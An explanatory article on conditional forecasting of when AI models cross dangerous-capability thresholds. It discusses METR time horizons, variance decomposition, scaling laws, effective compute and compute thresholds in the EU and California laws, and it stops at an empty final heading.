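# Conditional forecasts of when AI systems become dangerous, given compute, investment and policy

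## What is a conditional forecast of an AI hazard threshold?

A conditional forecast gives a probability or date for an outcome, assuming a stated condition holds. Central banks routinely publish such forecasts when they project inflation for an assumed path of interest rates. In AI policy, the outcome is often the crossing of a hazard threshold, a stated level of AI capability at which a serious harm becomes feasible. The condition may be an amount of computing power, a level of investment or a law. An unconditional forecast of the same outcome allows for every way that computing power, investment and the law could turn out.

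### Hazard thresholds

Several AI developers have written hazard thresholds into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the site AI Lab Watch, reproduces the definitions. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the High level if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

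The date matters because reaching these levels has consequences. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards while the model is still under development. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a comparable document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company commits to a fixed minimum standard of protection once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Such safeguards take time to build, as do laws. Governments have begun to legislate, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

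AI systems have already crossed some thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. "Could not rule out" describes the evidence, and a developer may announce a crossing before or after a model makes it. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it predicts the announcement or the crossing itself.

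Developers also watch for models that can automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains why in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*: some economic models predict that such automation could compress many years of progress into months. If that happened, AI systems would reach every other threshold sooner too.

### Inputs

An input is something uncertain that drives AI progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished model. Investment pays for both, and for staff and data centres. Regulation affects AI progress mostly through the other inputs, for example by capping the size of a training run or delaying a data centre.

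The inputs to a conditional forecast are hard to separate. AI systems now do part of the research labour, so better models speed up the work that produces better models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) estimates that this extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of experiment compute, though Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. This feedback continues even if a forecaster assumes a fixed amount of training compute.

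### The time horizon

Forecasters also need a measure of capability that they can follow over time. A common choice is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measurement at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. For each task they took the geometric mean of the successful human times as its length *t*. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and for each model the researchers fitted the curve

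P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success came out four to six times shorter.

Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more tasks, found faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of about 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

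METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of 27 hours measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish faster than people do. The human times behind the figure come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a long horizon in software does not by itself put a model over a biological threshold. A forecaster who infers one from the other has to explain how the two are related.

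The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at the present pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

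Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks models complete in those companies' own work. Part of that gap is expected, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and Naam's METR figures are estimates from a separate capability index, not direct measurements. Naam also claims that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. If this holds up, it would undermine a forecast more than the gap does, because a constant gap delays every date by the same amount, while slower growth delays later dates by more.

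### Three forecasts of one event

Suppose the event is that some model, by the end of 2028, crosses a biological threshold that no model has crossed yet. The numbers here are only illustrative. A forecaster might hold all three of these views at once:

- The event has a 40% chance.
- If the largest training run in 2028 uses at least ten times today's compute, it has a 50% chance.
- If a law takes effect in 2027 that requires a licence for the largest training runs, it has a 30% chance.

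The 40% is unconditional, and it has to agree with the forecaster's other beliefs. Write B for the event and C for the tenfold training run. Then

P(B) = P(B | C) · P(C) + P(B | not C) · P(not C).

If the forecaster gives the tenfold run a 60% chance, and gives B a 50% chance with the run and a 25% chance without it, the overall probability of B is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.40. A forecaster who states only the 50% doesn't have to estimate how likely the run is. But that figure still depends on guesses about everything the condition leaves open, such as how good training methods will be by then.

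Legislatures often act because something has alarmed them, so a licensing law may be more likely to pass in futures where models are more dangerous. The 30% then combines the law's effect with the evidence its passage gives about how dangerous models are. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation of a company that sells automated forecasts, describes separate tools for forecasting what follows if the world turns out a certain way and for comparing choices the customer controls.

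### Formats in use

Forecasting platforms usually present a conditional forecast as a pair of questions: how likely is the outcome if the condition holds, and how likely is it if the condition fails? Once the condition resolves, the platform cancels the question whose premise turned out false. The gap between the two answers is useful even before then. According to FutureSearch, nearly identical answers mean the condition has no bearing on the outcome, which is worth knowing. For example, a planner who had been watching compute could start watching something else. Some researchers connect many such questions into a conditional tree, a network of yes-or-no events that lead towards a final outcome.

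Expert surveys can use scenarios instead. A scenario is a named set of conditions that all hold at once, such as "compute growth halves from 2028 and no new law passes". Respondents assume the scenario is true and give their probabilities or dates. The idea predates its use in AI. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2004), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, noted that policymakers like to think in scenarios and showed that demographers could attach probabilities to outcomes within a scenario. For example, a forecast that assumes a particular birth rate should still show how uncertain the future population is.

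Other forecasters build a model that calculates a date from an assumed path for inputs. For example, the user enters how fast compute will grow, and the model estimates when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Model works this way, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions a simplified version by a METR researcher.

A toy version needs only simple arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches a month around September 2027. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, it reaches a month around June 2028. The real models replace the doubling time with assumptions about compute and research labour, so the user can vary more inputs, but the model can also be wrong in more ways.

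The formats all expose reasoning. Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, sees promise in this because the formats could make fuzzy mental models more legible. Two people who both answer 40% may agree about very little, and a few conditional questions would reveal their disagreements.

### Silent conditions

Many forecasts that look unconditional have an unstated condition. Hickman's earlier essay *Forecasting* says forecasters should make an all-things-considered forecast by imagining the possible worlds, judging the chance of the outcome in each, and averaging those chances, weighted by how likely each world is. People tend to leave some worlds out. Someone who says "40% by 2028" may mean 40% barring a war, a market crash or a moratorium. If that person also gives such a disruption a 15% chance, and the outcome a 10% chance if one happens, the unconditional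 figure is about 36%.

Unstated conditions do more harm when they differ from person to person. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, suggests that people disagree widely about AI risk at least partly because they assume different amounts of safety investment when they answer. The essay also recommends stating the condition because a warning that moves society to act can prove false as a result. A forecaster who states the condition can say "disaster if nobody responds" and "probably no disaster if they do" and stand by both.

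Forecasts that extrapolate a trend almost inevitably contain an unstated condition. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast started from the trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added some time in case progress had sped up. The prediction stated no condition, but extending the trend assumed that its causes, including years of rising compute and investment, would continue. By March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the median, though the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed by then.

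A conditional forecast can be wrong in two ways. Input error occurs when an input differs from what the forecaster assumed, as when investment collapses. Model error occurs when the forecaster is wrong about how the inputs affect the outcome, so it remains even when the inputs are known. For example, Davidson attributes some of the recent acceleration in AI progress to progress having become easier, apart from any increase in research effort. A forecaster who knew the research effort exactly would still have missed that part of the acceleration.

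A conditional forecast assumes the value of an input instead of predicting it. Someone who has to act on the forecast still does not know whether that assumption will hold. Does conditioning remove the input error, or only move it to another step? And how can a planner combine several conditional forecasts, each based on a different assumption, into one judgement?

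## How much error can fixing the inputs remove?

Fixing an input removes the uncertainty about it from the conditional forecast. That uncertainty returns when someone turns the result into an unconditional forecast, because they have to estimate how likely each value of the input is. The amount removed depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the input, and statisticians calculate it with the law of total variance.

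### The law of total variance

The variance of an uncertain quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which gives the spread in the original units. If Y is the outcome and X is the input, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]),

where E stands for an average. To find the first term, imagine learning the input, note how uncertain the outcome still is, and average over all the values the input could take. The second term measures how much the expected outcome moves as the input changes. Conditioning on X removes the second term. A forecaster who expects the same outcome whatever happens to compute has a second term of zero and gains nothing by fixing compute.

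The second term is small in the earlier example of a biological threshold. The chance of a crossing was 40% overall, 50% with a tenfold training run, which was 60% likely, and 25% without it. If a crossing counts as 1 and no crossing as 0, an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The total variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The first term is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1875, or 0.225, which leaves 0.015 for the second. Learning whether the run will happen would remove only about 6% of the variance, even though the run doubles the chance of a crossing.

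Publishing only the 50% leaves out the 0.015. A planner who has to act before anyone knows whether the run will happen needs a probability for it, which brings the 0.015 back. That probability can also be wrong. If the run really had a 30% chance, the overall figure should have been 32.5%, so it was wrong even though both conditional forecasts were right. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook chapter, warns that the ranges around a scenario forecast leave out uncertainty about the inputs. It adds that predicting the inputs is often harder than predicting the outcome directly, so forecasting the inputs first can make an unconditional forecast worse.

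### Input error and model error

The second term is the input error that the forecaster expects. The first term contains plain chance and whatever model error the forecaster already allows for. Neither term contains mistakes that the forecaster doesn't suspect. Suppose the forecaster predicts f(x) when the input is x, but the true average outcome at that input is m(x). The expected squared error is then

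Var(Y | X = x) + (m(x) − f(x))²,

where the variance is now the true one. Fixing the input at x does nothing to the squared gap. For example, a forecaster may believe that each doubling of compute buys half as much capability as it really does. That forecaster's dates will be too late for every compute path, and none of the stated ranges will reveal it. Once the true input is known, rerunning the forecast with it can help separate the two kinds of error.

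### An example with a date

Suppose a model will cross some threshold once the time horizon has doubled D more times. Each doubling of compute brings c doublings of the horizon, and compute doubles g times a year. The wait in years is

T = D / (c · g).

The formula assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the same assumption and estimates the ratio from past data. With the invented values D = 6, c = 1.5 and g = 2, the wait is two years.

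The forecaster is unsure of all three numbers. Taking natural logarithms turns the division into subtraction, log T = log D − log c − log g, and if the three errors are independent their variances add up. Let the standard deviations of the logarithms be 0.5 for D, 0.3 for c and 0.4 for g. A value of 0.4 means that the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 1.5 of the central one. The total variance is

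0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.50.

Fixing g removes the 0.16 and leaves a variance of 0.34, a cut of 32%. The range of dates narrows by less, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It falls from 0.71 to 0.58, or about 18%. The range with an 80% chance of containing the true wait runs from about 10 months to 5 years before the forecaster fixes g, and from about 11 months to 4 years and 3 months afterwards, which would make little difference to a planner.

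Removing a share s of the variance narrows the spread by a fraction 1 − √(1 − s), so fixing an input halves the spread only if that input accounts for three quarters of the variance. The share also depends on whether the forecaster measures T in years or on a log scale. In years, fixing g removes 27% of the variance.

D is the largest source of uncertainty in this example and accounts for half the variance. It is uncertain mainly because nobody knows what time horizon would make a model dangerous. Assuming a compute budget or a law does not settle that question, though testing models on dangerous tasks might.

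### Correlated errors

The sum above assumes the errors are independent, and they may well not be. An investment boom could pay for both more compute and more researchers, who then get more out of each doubling, so c and g would tend to be high together. But developers who can't buy more chips may work harder on efficiency, so that c rises when g falls.

Both c and g shorten the wait, so a positive correlation between them increases the total variance and a negative one reduces it. Fixing g also gives the forecaster some information about c, which reduces the remaining variance.

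| Correlation between log c and log g | Total variance | Variance left after fixing g | Variance removed | Central wait if g is 1 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% | 3.1 years |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 32% | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 49% | 5.2 years |

As the last column shows, a forecaster who halves g and leaves c alone will answer four years in every row and be wrong in two of them. To condition properly, the forecaster has to ask what else would probably be different if compute grew half as fast. Conditioning on compute therefore replaces some of the difficulty of predicting it with the difficulty of knowing how it is related to c, which is a source of model error.

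### Why one scenario can be more uncertain

The law guarantees a reduction only on average over the values of the input. For a particular value, the conditional forecast can be more uncertain than the unconditional one. In the biological example, the unconditional variance was 0.24. Given the tenfold run, the chance is 50% and the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no event.

The same thing happens with dates. In the example with independent errors, the unconditional standard deviation of T is 2.1 years. It falls to 1.5 years if compute doubles twice a year, but rises to 3.0 if compute doubles once a year. The forecaster is just as unsure about D and c in both cases, but the same proportional error amounts to more years when the wait is longer.

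Unusual conditions are also harder to forecast because there is less experience to go on. For a straight-line model fitted to n past observations, *Forecasting with regression* gives the approximate 95% range as

ŷ ± 1.96 σ √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)s²)),

where ŷ is the forecast, σ is the model's standard error, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the past inputs. The last fraction grows as the assumed input x moves away from x̄. A forecast for a year in which compute stops growing should therefore have a wider range than one for an ordinary year. Even this formula takes for granted that the straight line continues outside the data.

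### A measurement from economics

The best evidence on the size of the second term in real forecasts about AI comes from a survey about the economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Its respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average to complete.

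Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

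Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, unconditionally and within each scenario. For some outcomes, including economic growth, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and calculated the mean and variance for it implied by each person's other answers. They then pooled everyone's distributions and applied the law of total variance twice to split the variance, first by scenario and then by person.

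For economists' forecasts of average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to 2030, the variance divides as follows.

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
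| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to the second term of the law, which is 5.1% of the total before rounding. Telling the economists which of the two scenarios would happen would narrow the spread of their pooled forecast by less than 3% on average. The second and fourth rows show that the economists in this survey disagreed far more about what a given level of AI would do to growth than about how fast AI will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast it will improve.

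The between-scenario share is small because the forecasts differ little between scenarios. Economists' median growth forecast was 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Within a scenario, the pooled forecasts had a standard deviation well above one percentage point. Even if economists had raised their low probability of rapid progress to 50% and kept the same forecasts within each scenario, the between-scenario share would have been only about 8%.

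Assuming the rapid scenario also increased uncertainty. The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecast was 1.49 percentage points unconditionally and 1.36 in the merged slow and moderate scenario, but 1.98 in the rapid one. A government that asks economists to assume rapid progress will therefore get a less precise forecast than if it asked what they expect overall.

The method could have produced a very different result. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters both expect growth of 2% to 2.4% without rapid AI progress and 6% to 8% with it, and are fairly sure of those figures. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. The real economists thought growth depended much less on AI progress. The other groups' results were similar, with differences between scenarios accounting for 6% to 7% of the variance for growth to 2030.

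These figures are about economic outcomes, so a planner can't use them to estimate how much of the uncertainty about a hazard threshold comes from compute. The survey conditions on how capable AI becomes, which is close to what a hazard forecaster is trying to predict. Economists expected slow adoption, trade wars and ageing populations to hold growth back even if AI improved quickly, but none of those would stop a model in a laboratory from becoming able to help someone make a weapon.

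The scenarios are also coarse, so the survey understates how much variance exact knowledge of AI progress would remove. The example with T gives a rough idea of the difference. Fixing g exactly removed 32% of the variance, while learning only whether g will be in the top 14% of its possible values removes about 13%. If the same ratio applied to the economists, knowing exactly how far AI had progressed would remove about 12% of the variance in their growth forecasts instead of 5%, which would still leave most of it.

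Two other features of the analysis may push the share down. Karger and colleagues left out 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, because no possible merged scenario fitted their other answers. This can happen when someone expects rapid progress to change the outcome a lot but gives a narrow unconditional range, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people whose forecasts depended most on the scenario. Respondents may also have read the scenarios differently. Two people who assumed rapid progress could have had different amounts of robotics in mind, and the analysis would count that as disagreement about the economy. Judging by the written explanations, this was probably a minor problem, since people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

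### Forecasts with the inputs already fixed

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same law to a software intelligence explosion, an event closer to a hazard threshold. By definition, AI progress in such an explosion keeps accelerating even though two of the main inputs, compute and the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Tadepalli drew the model's six uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, and the explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, but a result so close to one half means that fixing compute and staff leaves the outcome about as uncertain as it could be.

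In the model, an explosion requires two ratios to be greater than one. The first is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. The second, estimated at 3.45, concerns how quickly AI takes over the research tasks that only people can currently do. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether the explosion occurs, and learning the other five quantities together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other quantities, so a forecaster could remove it only by learning them all.

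A quantity can be very uncertain and still account for little of the variance. Estimates of how well one research task can substitute for another vary widely, but learning the true value would remove only 2% of the variance, because it affects only the second ratio, which is above one in 85% of the draws. Efficiency progress matters so much because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten and plausible values lie on both sides of the threshold.

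These percentages describe uncertainty inside the model. Someone who knew all six quantities could work out the model's answer with certainty, but the model could still be wrong. For example, it leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, and Tadepalli regards a shortage of it as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

Models' forecasts of dates also remain uncertain after the inputs are fixed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same paths for compute and the number of human researchers in every simulation. Compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The simulations still reach 99% automation of AI research at different times, with a median in 2032. The date depends most on two parameters that link the inputs to the outcome: how quickly software improvements become harder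 to find and how much automation each gain in capability brings.

The more detailed AI Futures Model can be far more sensitive. According to METR, changing a single parameter could move its date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar weakness in older models that start from the computing power of the human brain, where modest changes in the biological assumptions can shift the forecast by decades.

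Forecasters have also had to correct the models themselves. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for full coding automation three to five years later. The change came more from improvements to the model than from new evidence about the world, and most of it came from a better account of how AI speeds up AI research. One of the forecasters then moved a personal median from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, which a range calculated from the model's own parameters would not have covered.

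Input error can be large too. Davidson's earlier model of AI progress, published in 2023, originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson had expected. AI Futures Project reports that with the newer figures, the same equations give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The whole shift of roughly a decade therefore came from the inputs, but only the part due to compute is clearly input error, because such a model also has to explain the pace of algorithmic progress.

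## Does training compute determine how dangerous a model is?

The simplest condition for a hazard forecast is "given a model trained with X FLOP". Developers can estimate that number before training begins, which makes it attractive to regulators too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to estimate it either from the model's size and the amount of training data or from the hardware the developer uses.

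To estimate how dangerous a model will be from its training compute, a forecaster has to use the compute to predict the training loss, the loss to predict test scores, and the scores to predict the harm the model could do. The predictions get less accurate at each step.

### From compute to loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual relationship as

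L(C) = αC^(−β),

where C is compute and L is the part of the loss that further training could still remove. Researchers fit α and β to small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. If β were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of that loss. The relationship is reliable as long as the training method stays the same. Two developers can spend the same compute on different mixtures of model size and data and end up with different losses.

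### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a model's loss can fall without any gain on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. Scores on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. The jumps are the biggest problem for a hazard forecast, because they can't be predicted from small models' scores.

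Small changes to an experiment also altered the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, as loss fell, scores changed direction in one project but improved steadily in another, although both trained models on the same collection of web text. The 39% figure may be too pessimistic for the largest models. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters, and one task that seemed to have no trend showed one when the models covered a wider range of losses.

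Better methods can improve predictions of task scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that predicts scores from the loss on individual words and word fragments instead of the average loss. The network beat a standard method by 44% on average across 66 tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of relevant text in the prompt as a second input, and its predictions remained accurate on new models spanning a thousandfold range of training compute.

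Broad measures of ability can also rise more smoothly with compute than scores on single tests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods barely changed between sizes. Time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and some of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. But a hazard threshold usually concerns one particular ability, and individual abilities are the hardest to predict.

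### From test scores to harm

No comparable equation predicts harm from a test score. A biological threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice, which a written test measures only indirectly. The harm also depends on what materials the person can get and on the safeguards around the model. Serious attacks using AI are too rare to fit a curve to.

The kind of training data can matter as much as the amount of compute. A chatbot trained with a hundred times the compute of ESM3, a model of proteins, could easily be worse at designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still put ESM3 in that category, partly because of the kind of data the model takes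 in and produces. This legal argument does not show that ESM3 has caused or would cause harm.

### Better algorithms

The same X also buys more ability each year. Forecasters allow for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold in

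log 10 / log 3.5 ≈ 1.8 years.

The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from eight months to three and a half years.

At the central rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If the slope of 0.45 applies, the 2026 model's time horizon would be five or six times that of a 2023 model trained with the same compute. A forecaster who gives X but no date therefore omits information that can matter more than a tenfold change in X.

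### Reinforcement learning and compute at use

Most scaling research concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change test scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. It can also teach a model to reason at length before answering, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that this can take very little extra compute.

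A model that reasons at length uses more compute on each question. Users can also spend compute on repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but the user still has to recognise the success. That is often easy in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run the code and see whether it works, but checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory. The same amount of compute used to run a model could therefore increase one hazard much more than another.

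Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative. Ansari also points out that software around the model, such as tools and a persistent memory, can turn a modest model into a powerful agent.

The recent growth of time horizons suggests that these extra inputs matter. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year. With a slope of 0.45, time horizons should then double about every eight months, close to the seven months that METR measured up to 2025. METR now reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. This comparison is rough, because the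 slope comes from only two families of models and METR has changed its tasks. But reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models probably explain part of the difference, and the essay links a bend in the trend around 2024 to reasoning models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability, even though its training run was far too small to produce that ability from scratch. A forecaster can therefore infer little about what the smaller model can do from its training compute without also knowing which model it learned from.

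Models that run on cheap hardware also gain frontier abilities quickly, partly because of distillation. The research group Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If the same lag holds for dangerous abilities, a home computer could run a model with a dangerous ability that only the largest models had a year earlier.

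### The falling price of a fixed score

Even a forecaster who specifies a budget for using the model has to say when it will be spent, because the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article from September, estimated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Costs fell about 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

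*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with the price falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models processed grew faster than the price of that text fell. Zhu's figure matters more to someone buying completed work from current models, while Roodman and Bye's is closer to what an attacker would pay for an ability that already exists.

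An attack that needs $100,000 of model use today would cost about $8,000 in a year if prices fell 13-fold, and $20,000 if they fell 5-fold. Many more people could afford either sum. But prices for using models also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, so they don't measure how fast training is becoming more efficient.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

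California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered some models distilled from a model above the threshold. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute used to run a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU's threshold may therefore miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities, unless regulators interpret "training" very broadly.

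The EU threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. Raising it would make sense if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. But if the law is meant to cover all models above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, by a factor of ten every 1.8 years at the central estimate.

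Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a split between those who support well-designed thresholds, those who consider compute too poor a proxy for risk, and those who would use it only alongside more direct measures of risk. Supporters usually defend compute as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using it to pick out models for further evaluation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the EU already treats compute as one of several ways to identify a risky model.

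This defence is reasonable because a filter can be useful without estimating how likely the danger is, which a forecast must do. A filter works if models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than models below it, and if regulators then test the ones above it. It can still miss specialised models, distilled models and models that become dangerous only with heavy use, so regulators need another way to find those.

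### Biological anchors and the compute-centric model

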